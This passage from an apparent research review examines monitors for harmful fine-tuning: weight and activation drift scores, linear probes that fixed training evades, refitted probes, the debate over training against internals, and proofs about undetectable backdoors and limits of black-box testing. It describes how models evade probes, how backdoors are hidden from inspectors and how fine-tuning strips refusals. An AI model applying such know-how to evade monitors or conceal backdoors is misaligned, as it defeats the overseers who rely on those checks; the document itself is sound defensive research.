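The timing does not fit the Alignment Instability Condition well. On Qwen3-8B, movement towards danger was fastest early in training, but under the theory it should start near zero and accelerate. The directions measured here differ from the theory's sensitive subspace, so the result doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that early gradients can sometimes give a warning. Some of the movement may also reflect the training method, because the danger directions and the harmless runs both came from ordinary supervised training, while the safety direction came from DPO.

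The researchers used the same directions to score individual training examples. For each example z, they computed the weight change ΔW(z) from a single training step, and added up over the adapted matrices

cos(ΔW(z), danger) − cos(ΔW(z), safety)

They ranked the examples by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, a public instruction dataset, 71.3% of harmful requests succeeded for the riskiest group, followed by 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% for the others in order. The ranking matched the order of the success rates in ten of twelve settings. Across all twelve, the lowest-scoring group had success rates between 0% and 13.8%, so a check on single training steps can be useful.

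This score measures a share of each step, which worked better than measuring an absolute amount. When the researchers stopped dividing each step by its length, examples with short answers scored too high, and the middle group became the most damaging.

The score's accuracy also depended on where the researchers computed the training step. For the danger part of the score, they used models that had already drifted during an earlier fine-tuning run, at points where safety was changing quickly. At less sensitive points, the success rate for the top group fell from 71.3% to 38.4% because the score was worse at finding the riskiest examples. This supports Springer and colleagues' warning that the starting point can be a poor place to look. The reported accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic. In three of the twelve settings, the researchers passed over the most sensitive checkpoint because its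 scores didn't consistently predict the damage.

They acknowledge that an attacker could use the scores to find damaging data. Data chosen that way would also look risky to a provider using the same score, so the greater concern is damaging data that the score ranks low.

### Drift in the activations

*RefusalGuard* describes a similar drift in activations and measures it as both an amount and a share. The researchers first found a few directions in the original model's activations that are associated with refusal. If h is the activation for a harmful prompt and Ph is the part of it along those directions, the amount is ‖Ph‖ and the share is ‖Ph‖/‖h‖. They tracked both while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

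| Checkpoint | Share | Amount (relative to the start) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 41% |

Both measures, the amount and the share, fell by almost a third. The length of the activation, which is the amount divided by the share, changed by only about 2%, so either measure would have been enough in this case.

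The final row matches the paper's results for ReFT, a method that freezes all the original weights and trains small add-on modules to edit the activations. If ReFT was used, a check that compared only the original matrices would have found no change, even though the model had lost many of its refusals. In that narrow sense, safeguards can be lost without moving in the watched directions. But the add-on has to come with the model, so a defender can examine it too, or reject models with unexpected parts.

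To test whether the drift causes the damage, the researchers penalised training for moving activations along the refusal directions. The strongest penalty reduced successful attacks from 41% to 7%, the rate before fine-tuning, and lowered a measure of general performance from 0.781 to 0.749. The penalty also protected models during harmless training. After fine-tuning on medical questions with the penalty, 4% of attacks from one standard set succeeded, compared with 35% after ordinary LoRA training. Accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% with the penalty and 79.2% with ordinary LoRA.

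The most relevant test trained Llama on ten harmful examples, pushing it to comply with harmful requests while leaving the refusal directions alone, much as an attacker would want. Llama still refused at least 98% of harmful prompts in three test sets, compared with between 25% and 31% after LoRA training on the same examples. It also answered 67% of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 76% for the LoRA model. The refusal results are encouraging for defenders, because training did not easily remove refusals while leaving those directions alone. But ten examples create only weak pressure, and a determined attacker could apply far more.

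### Does safety have directions of its own?

All these methods would work best if safety had directions that useful training doesn't share. *LSSF* (2026) argues that safety does have such directions, and that safety training acts through a shared low-rank subspace. Its proof keeps the strongest components of a layer's output on a calibration dataset. The proof assumes that changes that only suppress general abilities don't affect safety, and so won't be among those components.

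Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that safety and general learning don't separate in this way. In five models from the Llama and Qwen families, they took the weight updates from general alignment training and from training on safe answers, and used their strongest singular vectors to define candidate safety subspaces. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful examples.

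The candidate subspaces contained about the same share of the useful updates as of the harmful ones, and no more of either than random subspaces of the same size. But the part of an update inside them had more effect than an equally large random part. It improved mathematical performance more after useful training and raised harmfulness more after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are powerful for learning in general.

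They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, while mathematics performance fell more. They didn't find a better subspace elsewhere either. When they compared the main directions of alignment, harmful and useful updates, those of the harmful and useful updates overlapped most.

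The results for activations were similar. The main directions for mathematics prompts overlapped with those for harmful prompts, sometimes more than the directions for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other.

These results are a bigger problem for defences that delete a subspace than for monitors that examine directions within it. Two updates can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart, just as the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie in the same plane but have a cosine of zero. Probes may still work despite the activation result, because Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions in which activations vary most, while a probe can use a direction that accounts for very little of the variation.

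Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, asked whether existing methods can reliably locate the parts of a model responsible for safety. They examined four methods, which looked for individual weights, rows or columns of weights, parts of LoRA adapters, or whole layers, but could not reproduce the method for layers. If a safety region is a real feature of the model, different safety datasets should lead to the same region. They therefore ran each of the other three methods on ten datasets and measured overlap by dividing the number of components found every time by the number found at least once.

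In most settings this ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72, and in one it was 0.01. Li and colleagues call the overlap low to moderate, but comparing ten regions at once makes the ratio much lower. One method, which selected the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave a ratio of 0.29. If each region consisted of a common core and a remainder found in no other region, that ratio would mean the core made up about 80% of each region. Ten random selections of that size would almost certainly have no weight common to all ten. The regions seem to share a stable core, along with parts that depend on the dataset.

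However, the core isn't purely about safety. When Li and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions, the ratio for that method fell from 0.29 to 0.18, and it fell substantially for the other methods too. This is consistent with Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that safety and general ability are entangled.

Entanglement makes hiding harder for an attacker and detection harder for a defender. If the directions that matter for safety are also the most effective ones for learning, an attacker who avoids them may struggle to teach the model anything useful, and a defender who flags movement along them will also flag many honest customers. The false-positive rate is therefore crucial, but the Overlap Score experiments provide little evidence about it because they included only three benign datasets.

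## Does a refitted probe recover what a fixed probe misses?

Unlike weight checks, probes can fail because fine-tuning changes the activations they read, so the old w and b no longer fit. Training a new probe on the changed model should restore detection, but only if the model still represents harmfulness in a form that a probe can read. Studies from late 2026 suggest that it usually does, even after training that deliberately lowered a probe's score. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the right kind, which a defender facing an attacker may not have.

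### Fixed probes after ordinary training

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a probe fitted to one model still works on new models trained from it. For each of four open base models, Tsatsos trained a linear probe to separate safe from unsafe requests and applied it unchanged to two models trained from that base. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model.

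The requests came from XSTest, a public collection of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, and these changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On a second collection, which Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Probes fitted to the successors themselves scored only 0.006 to 0.034 higher on XSTest than the transferred ones, so refitting recovered little.

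The activations had nevertheless moved a good deal. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by between 17° and 35°. To see what this might do to a probe, suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, and let d′ be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the rotation were the only problem, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation after a rotation of θ. At 35° that is 82%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.85. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than the angle predicted in all four cases. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to w, where it can't affect the score w·h + b. The angle between two models'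 directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. When Tsatsos set each base-model probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second collection. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and 38% to 68% after transfer to the distilled models. A provider can reset a threshold using only harmless traffic, which is plentiful, but it needs harmful examples to measure how many attacks the new threshold misses.

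How much a fixed probe misses also depends on which token it is applied to. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that distinguish AI-written from human-written German texts. At the tokens of the text itself, probes transferred between the two versions with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′, although many were already at the maximum the test could measure, so small losses would not have shown. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Refitted probes could still detect authorship at that position, but in four of the six model families they did worse on at least one set of texts than probes on the base model.

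These losses may not carry over to safety probes, because authorship is a different property from harmfulness. The losses are still compatible with Tsatsos's results, because the probes there averaged the last eight tokens of the bare request, without the markers that normally introduce the model's reply. A fixed probe that reads the user's words may well keep working longer than one that reads the start of the answer.

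Laubrock also found that a probe can keep working while the model's behaviour changes. In the open model Apertus 1.5 8B, probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly both before and after post-training. The base model's own answers tended to rank the statements the wrong way round, but the post-trained model's answers ranked them perfectly. This resembles the split that Guo and colleagues found between recognising harm and refusing, and suggests that a working probe for dangerous requests can't show whether a model still has its safeguards.

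### Training a model against its own probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen rewarded models for low probe scores, which ordinary training doesn't do. They wanted to test whether probes could make an unsafe model safer without any other safety signal. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer had not trained to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals they had removed.

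At each step, the model wrote answers to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. A probe gave each token of the answers a score z, with positive scores indicating harm, and the researchers updated a LoRA adapter to reduce the loss

L = L_probe + β·L_KL

With a single probe, L_probe is the average over all tokens of max(0, 1 + z), where z is the token's probe score. A score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. Training therefore pushes each token's score down until it reaches −1, which is on the harmless side of the boundary with some margin.

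L_KL is the penalty for drifting from the base model. It compares the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary, harmless exchanges:

KL = Σ p_base · log(p_base / p_new)

The sum runs over the possible next tokens. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL is about 0.09. The researchers set β to 4 for Llama and 16 for Mistral, so this change would add about 0.4 to Llama's loss or 1.5 to Mistral's. The penalty covers only harmless exchanges, so it protects the model's usefulness without restricting changes to its answers to harmful requests.

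The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen (fixed) probe kept its original w and b throughout. A continuously updated probe carried on training from its current weights after every change to the model. A retrained probe started again from scratch after every change. Both kinds of refitting used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers as the first fit. The researchers ran these answers through the current model to get fresh activations, so they needed no new labels.

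They also varied the probe's design, mainly using either a single linear probe or a group of 16 non-linear probes that marks a token as harmful if any of the 16 does.

For each run, the table shows the least harmful checkpoint that kept at least 95% of the model's general performance. Harmfulness is the average score, from 0 to 1, of answers to 40 dangerous requests that the researchers did not use to choose the checkpoint. The AUROC columns show how well a linear probe trained from scratch afterwards could detect harmfulness.

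| Probes used in training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Fixed, one linear | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, 16 non-linear | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Updated, one linear | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Updated, 16 non-linear | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
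| Retrained, one linear | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Retrained, 16 non-linear | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

With fixed probes, the probe loss reached zero within 50 training steps, while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the 100 requests used to track training. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Updated probes greatly reduced harmfulness in both Mistral and Llama. They also did better than DPO with 750 pairs of answers, which left harmfulness at 0.15 for Mistral and 0.52 for Llama.

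The fixed probe failed because the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the threshold, though the two groups remained separate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful answers first score about 2 and harmless ones about −2, and training moves them to −1.5 and −4. A threshold of 0 now misses every harmful answer, but a threshold of −2.5 would still separate the groups. The provider could notice such a shift without any harmful examples, because the scores of harmless text would also have dropped.

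Each refit puts the probe's boundary back between the labelled harmful and harmless texts, so moving all the activations in one direction evades the probe only briefly. The updated probes turned by as much as 90° as the model's activations changed. Writing different answers then seems to have been an easier way for the model to lower the loss.

The different answers were not always good. At the selected checkpoints, models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Some answers reinterpreted the request, as when Llama answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Others looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. The probes penalised harmful content but provided no signal for what a good reply would look like.

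The honesty results were cleaner. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and general performance held up. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the checkpoints by their MASK scores.

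### What the new probes could still read

After training with updated probes, new probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. The fixed-probe rows in the table are more relevant to a defender because those models had evaded their probes and were still harmful. New probes also reached 0.85 to 0.90 on those models, so refitting recovered what the fixed probe missed in this experiment.

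An AUROC in this range may still be too low for a useful monitor, since the ordinary probe that Aremu and colleagues tested missed most harmful responses at a similar AUC. The new probes' scores of 0.91 to 1.00 on three other collections of harmful and harmless text are more promising. Dishonesty was harder to detect on new material, with an AUROC on the MASK prompts of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

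The main AUROC test used answers from a public dataset, not the trained model's own answers. It shows that the model still represents harmful text differently from harmless text when it reads them. A probe on a deployed model would have to flag answers the model itself writes, which may look different.

A refitted probe can also respond to text that only sounds harmful. In one case, a Llama model trained with an updated probe turned a request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers present this as a sign that the concept remains detectable. The same sensitivity to the word could equally cause false alarms, like those Tsatsos found on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

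### What the experiment implies about attackers

The researchers wanted a safer model, and their loss didn't reward harmful answers. When updated probes made evasion difficult, training could lower the loss by removing the harmful behaviour, and it largely did. An attacker would not accept that result, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can remain harmful while evading probes that someone keeps refitting.

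The fixed-probe runs are closer to an attack, because the model stayed harmful and its probe stopped working. The successful refit afterwards is evidence that refitting works as a defence, but only against an attacker who targets one probe and doesn't anticipate a new one. The optimisation pressure was also light, at 50 steps with 16 requests each. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* leaves stronger optimisation as an open question.

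The robustness tests don't fill this gap. After training with updated probes, Mistral's average harmfulness under two standard prompt attacks fell from 0.52 and 0.77 to between 0.01 and 0.03. A common weight edit meant to remove refusals changed the harmfulness of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama chat model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. The researchers acknowledge that none of these attacks was adaptive and that attackers have beaten similar defences by optimising against them directly. The weight edit is also a weak test of the models trained with updated probes, because they hardly ever refuse.

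Further fine-tuning easily removed the new safety. When the researchers trained four of their safer Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The ordinary Llama chat model barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. The safety may have been a small update that later training overrode, but the researchers did not test this. A provider that used this method and then let customers fine-tune the model could lose the benefit without anyone intending it. The researchers don't report whether a new probe could still read harmfulness after this second round of training, which is the case that matters most to such a provider.

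### Where the labels come from

Refitting doesn't always work this well. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that refitting probes on ordinary examples recovered little of the lost detection, but refitting them on labelled examples of the evasion recovered nearly all of it.

The two studies are compatible. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiment, training had shifted the model's activations for harmful and harmless text alike, so the researchers could detect the shift by running old labelled texts through the model again. Old texts are much less useful if the model processes them normally and behaves differently only in the cases the defender wants to catch. With a backdoor, for example, a provider could refit a probe on thousands of dangerous requests, but if none contained the trigger, the new probe would learn nothing about what happens when the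 trigger appears.

Refitting a probe to catch evasion requires labelled examples, so the defender must first find some evasions and confirm them. A defender who could do that reliably without the probe would have little need for it. The confirmed cases are also likely to come from less skilled attackers, so a probe refitted on them may catch similar attacks and still miss a different method.

Some defenders can partly escape this circle. A fine-tuning provider can read the customer's training data to guess which prompts will trigger the hidden behaviour. It can also make its own attacked models, as Youstra and colleagues did with ciphers, and train a probe on those. Both approaches depend on the provider thinking of roughly the right attack. A repository that receives only a finished model has less information to work with.

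Refitting on the wrong examples can even do harm. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper articles to short chat messages, the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. A safety probe refitted on one kind of harmful text could make similar mistakes on another, so a defender should test it on harmful examples from a different source before relying on it.

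### The dispute over training on internals

The same experiments bear on a dispute about whether developers should use probes in training. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the classic objection, which the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising detectable bad reasoning favours better reasoning, but it also favours bad reasoning that is harder to detect. In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training an AI with interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique".

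The argument became more pressing when Goodfire, an interpretability company, began to promote training methods that use model internals. Goodfire's *intentional design* describes breaking a model into meaningful parts, working out what each piece of training data would teach it, and intervening to change what it learns. Critics doubt that this avoids the problem, because training pressure could move to the parts that nobody understands.

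In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (February 2026), Nanda defends research in this area without endorsing its use in the most advanced models. He argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that whether internal measures are any worse is an empirical question. Internal measures might also help with things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. He thinks the strongest objection is that developers need interpretability as a test set, a check kept out of training. But he says it isn't yet clear how useful such a check would be, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts.

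Some people who replied to Nanda worried less about the research than about what companies would do with it. One argued that developers should have to show that a useful technique doesn't hide bad behaviour, but will instead assume it is safe until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda answered that interpretability includes more than one tool, so if linear probes fail, non-linear probes or other methods may still work.

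He was more concerned about regularly refitted probes than about fixed ones. He expected that one could probably fit a new probe after training against a fixed one. But refitting the probe during training pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe, and he thought this would eventually make probing impossible. The Zurich and Tübingen results support his first expectation but so far not his second, since new probes worked about as well after training with updated probes as after training with fixed ones. The one small sign of what he feared was that harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step.

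*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* rightly presents its results as evidence against a blanket ban on training against probes. They are much weaker evidence that the practice would be safe in a long training run on a far more capable model, because they come from fifty steps on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A developer who tried it would have good reason to keep some monitors, and the labelled data behind them, out of training. Those monitors would then be the defender's secret, much like the secret key in activation watermarking.

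## What mathematical results say about hiding a change from an inspector

A proof about hidden changes can cover every monitor of a given kind, including those nobody has built yet, while an experiment covers only the monitors tested. Since 2022, researchers have proved several such results about backdoors. In each, someone plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and an inspector tries to tell that model from one without it.

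### What the inspector can see

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

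A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than guessing whether a model contains it. "Efficient" means that the inspector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Theorists measure success by the inspector's advantage:

advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged|

A perfect inspector has an advantage of 1, and one who guesses has an advantage of 0. If the advantage can't exceed 0.01, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate catches at most 2% of backdoored models.

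A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can detect it just by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can detect it even with a complete description of the model, including the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model. An inspector who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. This guarantee doesn't rule out detection by an inspector who can read the weights.

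The white-box result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" would be an obstacle for inspectors, but the paper proves it for only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer of random units. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. An inspector who sees the weights, the data and those random numbers still can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The proofs assume that two problems are hard to solve, one about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and one about finding faint patterns in noisy data. Nobody has proved these assumptions, and a fast algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

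### From simple models to ordinary ones

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks trained by any method. The result assumes that every developer, honest or not, obfuscates the finished model before release, turning it into an equivalent program whose workings are unreadable. The proof requires a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs always give the same outputs, no efficient inspector can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. It also requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For language models, it also assumes a method of hiding messages in text.

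Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real models, and developers who publish open weights don't use them. A repository could reject any obfuscated model without finding out what it hides. This would produce almost no false positives as long as honest developers kept uploading ordinary weights.

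In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues came closer to practice with a result about pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Nobody can write down the distribution of honest pre-trained weights, so they compared a backdoored model with a clean copy of the original to which they had added random noise. They proved that, even for an inspector who knows the original weights, telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a certain kind of faint pattern in noisy data.

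The noisy copy makes almost the same predictions as the original. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that any detector that catches the backdoor must also flag clean models, which makes detection "fundamentally limited". This holds for a detector that must be correct about every clean model, but a repository only needs one with few false positives on the models people actually upload. If honest developers rarely add noise to their weights, a detector could flag every noisy copy and still meet that requirement. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing in their experiments, with an average advantage of 0.12, but these tests also used noisy copies as the clean models.

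The guarantee is also only asymptotic. The inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the model's layers get wider, but the theorem gives no rate, so it can't be used to calculate the advantage for any particular model. No one yet knows whether the backdoor could be made to work in a language model.

### When the weights hold almost no evidence

The results so far show computational undetectability, which depends on limits to the inspector's computing time. An inspector with unlimited time could find evidence of the backdoor in the weights, much as someone with unlimited time could break a code by trying every key. Statistical undetectability is a stronger property, meaning that honestly trained and backdoored models are so alike that even unlimited computing time would hardly help an inspector tell them apart.

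In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a result of the stronger kind in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measured the difference between honest and backdoored models by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance equals the largest advantage any inspector can have. If it is 0.1 and half of all models have backdoors, the best possible inspector is right 55% of the time.

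Their result applies to networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is at most

√(m/n)

Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration model compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, which gives 0.57, so the bound offers an attacker little assurance at that size. They leave the exact distance at that size for future work. They also show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly √(m/n), so the backdoor leaves a faint trace. An inspector who received many models from the same trainer, each with its own backdoor, could combine the evidence.

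The backdoor leaves so little evidence because honest models of this type have the same weakness. The backdoor lets its owner turn any input into a distant one that produces almost the same output. Honest models also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them in the backdoored model. An inspector with unlimited time could find a pair too, but that wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the model.

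The conditions are restrictive. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, the later layers must roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, and the model's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The owner can make two outputs match but can't choose what they are, which is far from getting a language model to answer a dangerous request.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box results, the backdoor for the random Fourier features model. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently construct stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

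### Spotting the trigger when someone uses it

An inspector who examines a model in advance has to find the backdoor without knowing the trigger. A monitor that runs during use has an easier task, because the trigger must eventually appear in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers 0 or 1.
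2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on x* but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could pick it, they could make the two cases look identical, and the defender could only guess.

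For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Take the rules "answer 1 if the number is above t", one for each t. They can give a single number either answer, but they can't answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one, so their VC dimension is 1. The highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

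max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

The VC dimension matters here because it also governs how many examples are needed to learn a function. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on random inputs, learns a replacement from them, and checks whether the replacement and the suspect function agree on the input in question. If ε is small enough, the sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the replacement behaves like the honest function even on the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

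These numbers are much less favourable for language models, because the VC dimension of a large network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the same 1.5% would hold only for backdoors that alter fewer than about one answer in 8 trillion. The general method also takes exponential time, so it is not a practical monitor.

Christiano and colleagues then limited the defender to polynomial time. If an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can efficiently defend that class by the method above. The reverse is false, as they showed with an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

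Christiano and colleagues also found a fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the questions on the path to the answer, since an unusually long path is a sign of a backdoor. This takes no longer than running the tree once. Like a probe, the defence uses information about how the tree reached its answer instead of learning a replacement for the tree, which is mildly encouraging for probes. But they say examples of such defences are scarce.

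Their negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size, meaning networks of logic gates whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits can carry out any computation practical on an ordinary computer, and neural networks can imitate them. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on this class, so no efficient monitor can detect triggers in every possible network.

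A monitor could still work on the networks that training normally produces. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their worst case, though it might obfuscate a model in a looser sense. They also say the defender could easily spot the trigger in their example if given one secret from its construction. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might help similarly. A company that hosts fine-tuning has that access.

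### How many tests it takes to find a rare behaviour

Suppose that a model misbehaves on a share ε of test inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random tests are enough to encounter the behaviour. The chance that m tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε)

This is no more than η if

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε

For a behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000, 95% confidence requires ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 tests, and 99% confidence requires about 46,000. A provider could easily automate that many tests if it had a reliable way to recognise the bad answers.

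A secret phrase is far harder to find. If one test prompt in a trillion contained it, a tester would need about 3 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Even if the phrase is rare in testing, it may be common in use, because anyone who knows it can include it in every prompt.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers helps little, if at all, against a trigger with no pattern. Srivastava shows that the chance of finding such a trigger this way is at most mε, where m is the number of tests and ε is the chance that a single random test finds it. With 1,000 tests and an ε of one in 10,000, the limit is 10%, compared with a 9.5% chance for random testing. But real triggers often leave clues, particularly in the training data. An auditor who follows these clues, as Egler and colleagues' agent did, in effect raises ε.

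Access to the model's internals changes what the number of samples depends on. Suppose that a probe flags a share α₁ of triggered inputs and correctly clears a share α₀ of the others, and define its quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. If a share p of the inputs in use contain the trigger, the share that the probe flags is

q = γp + (1 − α₀)

The defender can measure q and solve for p. With α₁ = 0.9 and α₀ = 0.99, γ is 0.89. If the probe flags 1.89% of conversations, the trigger appears in 1% of them, since (0.0189 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.01. The number of samples needed to estimate p to a given accuracy grows as 1/γ² and doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing. But the samples must come from real use, so users may encounter the problem before the defender measures it.

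Srivastava also gives a bound for estimating the average harm in use to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η:

m ≥ (18/(γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

For the same probe, with r and η both 0.05, this is about 50,000 inputs from use and as many from testing. This figure is unreliable because the proof has a gap. Its correction for the probe's errors is exact only if the probe is perfect or flags exactly half of all inputs. The simpler estimate of p doesn't have this problem.

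Both estimates assume that the defender knows how well the probe works, but an adaptive attacker would try to change that. If fine-tuning lowered α₁ from 0.9 to 0.3 without the defender noticing, the probe would flag 1.29% of conversations, and the defender would estimate that 0.3% contained the trigger when the true share was still 1%.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

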